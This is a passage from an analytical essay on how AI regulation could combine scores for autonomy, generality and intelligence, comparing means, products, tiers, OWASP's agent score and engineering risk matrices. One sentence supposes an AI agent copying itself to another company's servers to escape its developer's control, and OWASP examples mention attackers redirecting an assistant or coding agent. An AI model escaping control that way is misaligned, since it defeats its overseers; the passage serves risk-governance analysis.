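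Ranking, standardisation and min-max scaling are also a problem in a law because a system's score depends on which other systems it is compared with. Suppose the existing agents can take 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions. If a rival releases one that can take 100,000, min-max scaling lowers the scores of the 1,000-action and 10,000-action agents. The legal duties attached to those two would then loosen, although they are as dangerous as before. A fixed reference point, such as Aguirre's comparison with human experts, would avoid this.

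### Setting the weights

With equal weights, the passive expert adviser has a mean score of 0.72 and the driverless car 0.60. If autonomy counts for half and the other two properties for a quarter each, the car rises to 0.68 and the adviser falls to 0.61. Their ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much autonomy matters, which a regulator has to make even when choosing equal weights.

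Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' score. Under equal weights, a system with 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory gets nine points from the two abilities, and so does a system with 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed, even though, in Reynolds's view, the first lacks something essential to general intelligence and the second is merely slow. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth.

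Weights can decide whether a law applies to a whole class of products. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality by giving half the weight to the average of several cognitive domains and half to sensory and motor ability. A program with perfect cognitive scores and no sensory or motor ability gets 0.5, well below a threshold of 0.8. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so the same program could get a full score.

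Some schemes leave the weights to the user. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy (A), reversibility (R), blast radius (B, how far damage could spread) and the rate at which its decision policy changes (M). The score is

w_A × A + w_R × R + w_B × B + w_M × M,

where each institution sets its own weights, which must sum to one. A provisional threshold of 2.5 triggers mandatory controls. With equal weights, an agent needs 10 of the 12 possible points. An agent with the lowest rating for autonomy and the highest for everything else reaches exactly 2.5 and needs the controls. If the institution raises the weight on autonomy to 0.4 and sets the others to 0.2, the same agent drops to 2.2 and does not. That flexibility suits a bank that wants to manage its own risk, but a law could hardly let each company choose the formula that decides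 its duties.

In a product, weights have to be exponents, because multiplying one property by a constant changes every system's score by the same proportion and leaves the order alone. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses exponents to combine a model's safety score s with its capability c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

A higher score is better, and a slider on the dashboard sets w. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets 80 if w is 0, 57 if w is 0.5 and 40 if w is 1. When w is 1, a more capable model gets a lower score regardless of its safety score.

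### The six systems under five rules

After setting the scales and weights, the regulator still needs an aggregation rule. The table applies five such rules to the six example systems, using equal weights.

| System | Mean | Product | Lowest score | Highest score | Strong properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Driverless car | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 |
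| Passive expert adviser | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Near-miss agent | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Just-over agent | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Held-back agent | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2 |

The mean and the product happen to rank these systems in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. The adviser's mean is almost nine-tenths of the just-over agent's, while its product is less than half of the agent's.

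The held-back agent ranks first under the mean, the product and the highest score, but the ban permits it and prohibits only the just-over agent, which scores well below it. This looks more like a weakness of the ban than of the scores. A regulator who permits the held-back agent and prohibits the just-over agent needs a reason to think a 0.02 difference in autonomy outweighs a 0.19 lead on each of the other properties.

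Counting strong properties, as Aguirre's tiers do, produces the strangest ranking, with the near-miss agent last, behind the protein predictor. If the agent's developer raises each property by 0.03, it jumps from tier 0 to tier 3 because all three scores cross their thresholds at once. If progress in AI tends to raise the three properties together, the four tiers will work much like a single cutoff. The middle tiers will catch systems that are strong in only one or two properties, but they will give little warning of balanced ones.

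Both kinds of cutoff aggregate the scores and apply a threshold to the result. The ban applies a threshold of 0.8 to the lowest score, and a disjunctive cutoff applies the same threshold to the highest score.

### Compensation

A rule allows compensation when a high value on one property can make up for a low value on another. Suppose the held-back agent's developer keeps generality and intelligence at 1 and continues to reduce autonomy. Autonomy has to fall to 0.43 under the mean, or 0.53 under the product, before the agent scores no higher than the just-over agent. Under the lowest score, the held-back agent already scores below the just-over agent, because high generality and intelligence can't make up for low autonomy.

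Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts such rules into a single family, the generalised means. For three properties the formula is

M = ((A^p + G^p + I^p) / 3)^(1/p),

and the exponent p controls how much compensation the rule allows. With p = 1 it is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (here the cube root of the product), which ranks systems just as the product does. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati stops at the ordinary mean, but if p rises without limit the result approaches the highest score.

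Fourati criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which is the ordinary mean of ten ability scores, because a mean can hide a complete failure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Fourati replaces the ordinary mean with the generalized mean, averaged over all values of its exponent p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure, a point above the original) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

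The stricter measure responds much more to a system's weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, the ordinary mean would gain three points, while Fourati's measure would rise substantially. But strict rules work poorly with zeros, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one part in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of one part in a thousand would give about 31%, so the choice of an arbitrary constant can change the score as much as a real improvement does.

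In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a test depends on how hard the designers made the questions, so two percentages can agree by chance. The general criticism of the mean does not depend on this comparison.

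The same choice arises inside each property. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction and planning but none for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the same results would be 19% with the original weights, or about 5% with equal ones. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes a safety-testing pipeline that can average a model's scores on the same test item under different conditions, or keep only the worst score. A model that behaves well nine times and disastrously once would average 90, but would score 0 if only the worst response counted.

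Fourati calls the stricter measure conservative, which is true if the aim is to avoid exaggerating progress towards AGI. But in a law that attaches duties to the score, the measure is lenient towards systems with uneven abilities, because a system that scores 24% has lighter duties than one that scores 58%. Whether that leniency is safe depends on whether a system can get around its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe models using a long working memory in place of the long-term memory they lack, or using search tools when their own recall is unreliable. They consider these workarounds brittle, but to the extent that they work, a mean reflects real compensation that the lowest score misses.

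### When to add and when to multiply

Adding scores suits harms that occur separately. A medical chatbot might leak patients' records and also give bad advice. Stopping the leaks wouldn't reduce the harm from bad advice, so the total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each.

Multiplying suits properties that amplify each other. Autonomy lets a system act without waiting for anyone, which matters more when the system is competent and can take on many kinds of task. If a developer raises a system's autonomy by 0.1, the mean rises by 0.033 for any system, but the product rises by 0.1 × G × I, which is 0.086 for the passive expert adviser and 0.0095 for the protein predictor. The same increase in autonomy therefore adds about nine times as much to the adviser's risk score as to the protein predictor's, which fits Aguirre's account of why the combination is dangerous.

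However, multiplying scores requires scales that measure quantities, and ratings from 1 to 5 only give an order. A product can also be falsely reassuring, since the protein predictor's score of 0.01 doesn't account for misuse. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues against any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. The paper agrees that danger in an autonomous system comes from several properties together, but harm from misuse or careless deployment depends on other conditions, and a single product hides the difference.

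The natural solution is to give each route to harm a separate score. The score for loss of control could be the product of autonomy, generality and intelligence, while the score for misuse could depend on expertise in dangerous subjects. The regulator could then add the scores together or use the highest one.

### Taking the highest tier on any axis

Toh and Jain let the worst one decide. Their model governs who may have access to an AI system, and it places each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field of use, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. Each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

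T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may download its systems anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging and no public download. A developer cannot move a powerful model to tier 1 by declaring it educational, because the capability axis would still indicate a higher tier.

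This rule is disjunctive, so a low score on one property can't offset a high score on another. The passive expert adviser would go into tier 3 if its capability reached the frontier, even if it could do little by itself. Toh and Jain also want biological design systems placed in a higher tier than general systems of equal capability, so the rule could catch a dangerous protein-design system that the ban and the product both miss.

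The drawback of using the maximum is that it does not account for dangerous combinations. Once one axis puts a system in the top tier, raising the others changes nothing, so an agent that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence could face the same rules as a passive specialist. Adding axes also puts more systems in the top tier. If each of four independent axes put one system in ten there, the top tier would contain about 34% of all systems.

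*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a good test of when a maximum is appropriate, which is whether any single dimension can open a path to unchecked harm. It measures automation by who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they would detect a failure. Suppose a system's decisions need approval (0.5) and are easy to override (0.1), but its failures stay hidden for a long time (0.9). The maximum is 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the product is 0.045. People won't use the override if they don't notice the failure, so 0.9 seems the most accurate of the three. However, the paper wrongly describes a product as low only when every dimension is low. That is true of the maximum, whereas a product is low whenever any one dimension is low.

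A framework can also use both an average and a maximum. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates companies' own AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages those that apply. An agent with one rating of 3 and eleven of 1 averages 1.17, close to the minimum of 1. The framework therefore also considers the highest single rating when choosing the final tier.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

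OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has one of the most fully developed scores in this field. Its *AIVSS Scoring System for OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks* (2026) starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating of how severe a software flaw is, and adds to that rating based on the features of the agent in which the flaw occurs.

An assessor rates ten features at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, memory that persists between sessions, opacity and the ability to modify itself. The formula is

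score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M.

F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak protective measures to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS rating of 2.1 and an F of 6.5, with the other settings at their defaults. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the score to 7.1, and OWASP classes that as high. In another example, an attacker makes a coding agent infect a company's internal systems. That flaw has a CVSS rating of 9.4, and its score rises only to 9.9.

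OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a force multiplier, but the formula does not multiply severity. Leaving protective measures aside, it can be rewritten as

10 − score = (10 − CVSS) × (1 − F/10 × T).

The two factors on the right are safety margins, and the score approaches 10 as either one approaches zero. This makes the rule a softened version of "any one is enough". A flaw with zero severity would score 9.7 in an agent with every feature at its maximum. If agents multiplied the harm from a flaw, that flaw would score zero.

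High scores on some of the ten features can also offset low scores on others, because OWASP adds them with equal weights. The manipulated assistant has no access to tools and only partial autonomy, yet its other features are enough to put it in the high band. Autonomy counts the same as a natural-language interface. If a person had to approve every action of the coding agent, F would fall from 9 to 8 and the score would still round to 9.9, unless the assessor also counted the approval as a protective measure. Protective measures have a much larger effect, and strong ones reduce the score of even the worst possible flaw to 6.7, just below the high band. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to revise it with experience.

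OWASP acknowledges that the score has little precision. It tells assessors not to average scores across flaws, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical. The score is most useful for locating the source of a problem. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS rating, as with the manipulated assistant, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the flaw.

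### Attaching duties to the score

Some duties can rise smoothly with a score. Suppose a law sets the required hours of independent testing at 1,000 times a system's product score. The protein predictor would need about 10 hours, the driverless car 126 and the adviser 257. The near-miss agent would need 475 and the just-over agent 531, so crossing 0.8 on every property would add about 57 hours. The held-back agent would need 790. Fees, insurance and inspection frequency could work the same way.

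Other duties have no halfway point, since a developer either needs a licence or does not. Schemes that use such duties have to divide the score into bands, which reintroduces cutoffs. OWASP's high band begins at 7.0, and the finance framework's mandatory controls begin at 2.5. In OWASP's scheme, a committee uses the scores and its own judgement to class each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The class determines how much testing the agent needs and whether senior managers must approve its release.

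Toh and Jain describe a smoother rule within their tiers that sets a maximum breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download. The maximum cannot increase when capability, autonomy or the consequences of failure increase, and cannot decrease when demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. These conditions don't determine how steeply the maximum falls. A regulator could satisfy them with a gentle decline or with a sudden drop just below the ceiling, and developers would have very different duties in the two cases.

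### One formula for both designs

A single formula can produce either a gentle score or a ban, depending on the slope. It uses the logistic function,

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when z is far below zero, equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 when z is far above it. Apply it to each property's distance from 0.8 and multiply the results:

R = s(k(A − 0.8)) × s(k(G − 0.8)) × s(k(I − 0.8)).

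Each factor rises gradually from 0 to 1, and their product is high only when every factor is high. The constant k sets how steep the rise is. A factor goes from 10% to 90% over 0.44 of the scale at k = 10, and over 0.044 at k = 100.

| System | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Driverless car | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
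| Passive expert adviser | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Near-miss agent | 0.09 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Just-over agent | 0.14 | 0.39 | above 0.999 |
| Held-back agent | 0.37 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |

At k = 10 the formula behaves like the graded scores. The near-miss and just-over agents score fairly close together, and the held-back agent scores highest because its perfect generality and intelligence make up for its slightly lower autonomy. The just-over agent overtakes it at a k of about 76, and by k = 100 the near-miss agent's score is almost negligible. At k = 1,000 the formula works almost exactly like the ban, with a result near 1 for the just-over agent and near 0 for all the others.

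As k increases, strength in one property stops making up for weakness in another. When k is very small, R ranks systems exactly as the mean does. When k is large, the switch for a property well above 0.8 is already fully on, so raising that property further cannot offset a weakness elsewhere.

The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on how steeply risk actually rises as systems approach the triple intersection. If the true curve resembles k = 10, a ban at 0.8 treats almost equally dangerous systems differently and permits the worst of the six. If it resembles k = 1,000, a graded score imposes duties on many harmless systems and understates the risk from the few dangerous ones.

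Nobody has measured this slope, and there are plausible arguments for both a sudden and a gradual rise in risk. Some abilities make a sudden difference once complete. An agent that can copy itself to another company's servers may escape its developer's control, while one that fails at the last step stays where it is. But each property combines many skills, as the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate. If these skills mature at different times, the total risk can rise gradually even though each skill arrives abruptly.

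The slope could also differ between properties. If risk rises sharply with autonomy (k = 100) but gently with generality and intelligence (k = 10), the just-over agent scores 0.20 and the held-back agent 0.21. The two then deserve nearly the same treatment, but the ban still prohibits only one of them.

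## What safety engineering learned from risk matrices

Engineers were sorting hazards into classes by ordered ratings long before anyone proposed doing this for AI. Their usual tool is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk class from two ratings, typically how likely a hazard is and how severe its consequences would be. In the example below, both ratings run from 0 to 1 and are divided into thirds. Each cell gives its range of risks, calculated as likelihood times severity.

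| | Low severity (0–0.33) | Medium severity (0.33–0.67) | High severity (0.67–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood (0.67–1) | Green, 0–0.33 | Yellow, 0.22–0.67 | Red, 0.44–1 |
| Medium likelihood (0.33–0.67) | Green, 0–0.22 | Yellow, 0.11–0.44 | Yellow, 0.22–0.67 |
| Low likelihood (0–0.33) | Green, 0–0.11 | Green, 0–0.22 | Green, 0–0.33 |

Each colour in a risk matrix stands for an instruction. In the oil industry, according to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means somebody should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must reduce it.

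Because the ranges overlap, the matrix can rank a lower-risk hazard above a higher-risk one. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 has a risk of 0.12 and is rated yellow. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.30 and a severity of 0.90 has a risk of 0.27, more than twice as high, but is rated green.

The best-known study of such errors is Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, rated with the matrix from an older edition of the US military's safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably deserve the top rating for frequency. The hourly leak is rated a medium risk because the severity of spilling an ounce is negligible, while the weekly leak is rated high because its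 severity is at least marginal. Yet the hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. The 2012 edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, has four risk levels instead of three, but with the same severity ratings it would still rank the hourly leak lower, with the hourly leak rated medium and the weekly leak serious.

The error arises because the top frequency rating has no upper limit, so a leak every twelve minutes and a leak every week get the same rating. An autonomy scale has the same problem if its top level covers every system that works without supervision, whether for an afternoon or for a year.

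### Cox's three conditions

No matrix can avoid all such errors, so Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should at least meet. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains these conditions, which take risk to be likelihood times severity.

- **Weak consistency:** every hazard in a red cell is a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell.
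- **Betweenness:** a small rise in both likelihood and severity never moves a hazard from green straight to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, at least at the extremes. A cell may be yellow only if it lies between red and green cells, or if its range of risks overlaps with both.

These conditions leave very little choice about the colours. Weak consistency alone implies that a red cell and a green cell can never share an edge. Hazards of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve, because a less likely hazard must be more severe to carry the same risk. The edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. If someone recoloured the cell for medium likelihood and high severity red, it would sit directly above a green cell. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.70 would then be red with a risk of 0.24, while one with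 a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95 would be green despite its higher risk of 0.30.

Since red and green cannot touch, a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours. Red also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells contain risks close to zero. Under all three conditions, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and the row and column next to them cannot be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible colouring, the one in the table above. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with red in the four cells at the top right, and Krisper reports that a five-by-five matrix has two. These results hold for evenly divided scales that start at zero.

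Many real matrices fail the test. According to JPT, most of the papers examined in a review of oil industry practice contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Cox's conditions also apply to laws about AI. A ban on the triple intersection has only two classes, legal and prohibited, which share a boundary. If risk is the product of the three properties, the ban cannot be weakly consistent at any threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it ranks the held-back and just-over agents in the wrong order.

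Aguirre's tiers do better because they satisfy weak consistency. On all three properties, every RT-3 system scores at least 0.8 and every RT-0 system scores less, so any formula that rises with each property will rank every RT-3 system higher. However, the near-miss agent's jump from RT-0 to RT-3 violates betweenness. Moving the thresholds would only move the jump, but an extra tier for systems that score at least 0.7 on every property would remove it.

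### When likelihood and severity move in opposite directions

Cox's most serious finding is about hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Such hazards are common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

A two-by-two risk matrix might divide likelihood and severity at 0.5 and class hazards as low risk if they are low on both scales, medium if they are high on one, and high if they are high on both. Suppose that each hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.10 then has a likelihood of 0.65, so the matrix classes it as medium, although its risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 has a likelihood of 0.375 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix classes it as low. In this example, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one. A manager who uses the matrix to choose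 between a medium hazard and a low one will always put the smaller risk first, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in data on 12 infections that can pass through blood transfusions. They estimated how common each infection was, mainly among Canadian blood donors. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, every infection their matrix classed as medium was a greater risk than every infection it classed as low. The data included no high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced the worst ones. The largest risk in the low class was about a thousand times the smallest.

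They found errors only after they fitted a curve to the data and used it to generate four more hazards. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. This confirms that the problem can arise with realistic numbers, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because the reversal depends on invented hazards and an uncertain curve.

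For AI, the danger of misranking depends on how developers build their systems. Classes based on autonomy, generality and intelligence will mostly rank systems correctly if the three properties rise together. But if developers keep their most capable systems passive and let only weak ones act autonomously, the properties will be negatively correlated, and counting strong properties will tend to rank lopsided systems above balanced ones, as it does with the protein predictor and the near-miss agent.

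### Matrices as aids to discussion

People who defend risk matrices mostly accept these criticisms but see the rating as only part of a matrix's value. Julian Talbot (2018), who advises organisations on risk, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and gets people to discuss their risks, and that this is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning matrices, as long as people use the result to inform a decision rather than to make it. Engineers continue to build new ones. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, a 2025 study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, acknowledges the weaknesses of risk matrices and then adapts one.

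Another defence of risk matrices is that organisations often lack the data for anything better. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), a US Naval Postgraduate School paper, argues in reply that experts would do more good by helping to build a quantitative model. For earthquakes, for example, geologists can estimate their frequency and strength, engineers can estimate the damage, and a simulation can combine these estimates into a range of costs.

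Wall also objects that matrices conceal value judgements. A US Army matrix scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, then weights them 0.4 and 0.6, without explaining the scores or the weights. (Wall writes the formula as a product, but the numbers in the cells are weighted sums.) Even a complete forecast of costs does not determine whether a risk is significant. In Wall's earthquake example, two decision-makers can use the same forecast and disagree. One who regards costs above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, but one who sets that threshold above about 28 does not. In a law about AI, the legislature should make such judgements, and a formula with unexplained weights takes them away from it.

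*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, participants answered 18 questions comparing risks. Those who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read a short paragraph averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, each step on the axes stood for a fivefold increase. Participants averaged 10.4 correct answers when the labels read 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, but 7.6 when they read 1 to 5. People apparently take equally spaced numbers to mean equal steps even when told otherwise, so a regulator who numbers levels of autonomy from 1 to 5 should expect the same mistake.

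Those experiments tested understanding, but a matrix also needs different people to give the same hazard the same rating. For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, Karanikas and Kaspers asked ten accident investigators to rate 12 real events and found low to moderate agreement. In a related study, only four of 14 experienced pilots gave judgements reliable enough to use. These groups are small, but Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international standard on risk assessment also lists significant variation between raters among the method's limits.

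Defending risk matrices as a way to start discussion does little to justify writing them into law. People in a workshop can overrule a strange result, but when a statute attaches a licence or a ban to a risk class, the result becomes the decision, which is the use that Vatanpour and colleagues warn against. If a regulator wants the benefits of discussion, officials need some power to depart from the class and a duty to give reasons when they do.

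### Adding three ratings for cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires engineers to rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would matter. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. A higher controllability rating means less control, and C3 covers events that are difficult or impossible to control.

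The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D having the strictest requirements. Events below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need only the normal care that goes into any car part. Krisper's shortcut for finding the level is to add the three class numbers. The full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* matches this shortcut for all 36 combinations.

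| Sum of the class numbers | Level | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | 1 |
| 9 | C | 3 |
| 8 | B | 6 |
| 7 | A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

Suppose a fault disables a car's brakes. The crash could kill someone (S3), drivers need their brakes on every trip (E4), and few could stop the car another way (C3), so the sum is 10 and the level is D. If an early warning let most drivers pull over safely, controllability would improve to C2 and the level would drop to C. If instead the fault mattered only in a situation that most drivers meet a few times a year, exposure would be E2 and the level would drop from D to B.

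Level D, like a ban on the triple intersection, applies only when all three ratings are at their highest. But a hazard that misses the top class on one rating drops only one level and keeps most of its requirements, whereas an AI system that misses one threshold escapes the ban completely.

Krisper also describes all three scales as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each class stands for some multiple of the class below. Adding the scores is therefore roughly equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If one class up meant ten times the exposure, ten times the harm or a tenth of the control, each additional point would mean about ten times the risk. The method breaks down if a step means ten times as much on one scale and twice as much on another, which an ordered scale allows.

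The six example systems show how such a scheme might work for AI. It would put each property in class 1 if it scores below 0.4, class 2 if it scores from 0.4 to just under 0.8, and class 3 if it scores 0.8 or more, then add the class numbers. A sum of 9 would give level D, 8 level C, 7 level B and 6 level A. Systems with a sum of 5 or less would have no special duties.

| System | Classes for autonomy, generality and intelligence | Sum | Level | Aguirre's tier |
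|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | None | RT-1 |
| Driverless car | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | A | RT-1 |
| Passive expert adviser | 1, 3, 3 | 7 | B | RT-2 |
| Near-miss agent | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | A | RT-0 |
| Just-over agent | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | D | RT-3 |
| Held-back agent | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | C | RT-2 |

This clearly improves on counting strong properties. The near-miss agent now has some duties, and the held-back agent no longer shares a class with the adviser. The near-miss and just-over agents are still three levels apart, because the small difference between them crosses three boundaries. ISO 26262 has the same weakness, since an event rated S2, E3 and C2 is level A, and raising each rating by one step makes it level D. But raising all three ratings by one step can't take an event from QM to D.

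Class boundaries matter a great deal to a manufacturer. Krisper estimates that going from D to C halves the effort of developing a product. Yet the standard's examples describe E2 as a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and E3 as once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that comes up eight times a year does not clearly fit either description. Engineers can also rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two can change the class.

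Manufacturers may also meet a high level by dividing the work among parts with lower levels, if the parts are independent and do not fail for the same reason. This would be hard to copy for AI. Two agents that check each other's work are unlikely to be independent if both run on the same model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) shows what can go wrong when engineers multiply ratings. Engineers list the ways each part of a product could fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 for detection means inspections and tests are very unlikely to catch the problem. They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, which companies traditionally used to decide what to fix first.

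The number is less precise than it looks. The 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct values, with none between 900 and 1,000. Many combinations share a value, and 24 of them give 60. A failure that could kill the driver (10), seldom occurs (3) and almost never gets past inspection (2) scores 60. So does a slight annoyance (2) that happens constantly (10) and is fairly easy to catch (3).

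The steps between ratings are also uneven, since lowering a rating from 2 to 1 halves the risk priority number, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces it by only a tenth. Besides the usual objection to multiplying ordered ratings, Krisper points out that the severity scale mixes annoyances, loss of function and threats to safety. Krisper also notes that better detection can greatly reduce the number without making the hazard any less severe.

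In 2019 the main American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table in their joint handbook. The old number was the product of three ratings, for severity, occurrence and detection, and treated them as interchangeable. Engineers still give the same ratings, but the table turns them into a high, medium or low priority for action. It puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection, so two failures with the same product can have different priorities.

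A regulator who rated autonomy, generality and intelligence from 1 to 5 and multiplied the ratings would have the same trouble on a smaller scale, with 125 combinations and only 30 distinct results. A lookup table could instead assign a class to each combination. It could treat high autonomy with high intelligence as more dangerous than high autonomy with high generality, for example, which a count or a simple product cannot do. The regulator would have to defend 125 choices, but each would be visible. A table still has boundaries, so a small change in a rating can move a system into another class.

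### Grading military software by its control

The closest precedent for grading AI by autonomy is in the Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. For most hazards, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to estimate. It can't be estimated from past failures, since most software is written for a particular application and one program's record is a poor guide to another's.

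Engineers find the software's control category and the worst accident it could contribute to, then read off a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
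| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test its safety in depth. An index of 4 requires only safety tests, and an index of 5 requires nothing further.

The table can represent properties that amplify each other. If severity is negligible, autonomous software has the same index as software that merely influences an operator. If severity is critical, their indices differ by three levels. The values also do not follow a simple sum. For autonomous software, the index goes from 1 to 3 as severity falls from critical to marginal, skipping 2. Whoever drew up the table could choose that jump, which would have been difficult with a formula.

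The category definitions are useful for AI because they depend on whether anyone can intervene in time. Software is autonomous if it controls hazardous equipment and no person or safety mechanism has a planned way to detect a fault and prevent an accident. It is semi-autonomous if independent safeguards have time to act. Software that only displays information is also semi-autonomous if an operator must respond to it immediately to prevent an accident. Software is influential if an operator uses its information but does not have to act on it to prevent an accident.

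Whether the user has time to check a system's advice is a better test of passivity than whether the system acts by itself. The passive expert adviser scores 0.30 for autonomy because its user makes the decisions. But the same adviser is probably influential if the user is a doctor with an hour to check a recommendation against other sources, and semi-autonomous if the user is a power-grid operator with ten seconds to follow its instructions. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the setting, and a regulator cannot score it by testing the model alone.

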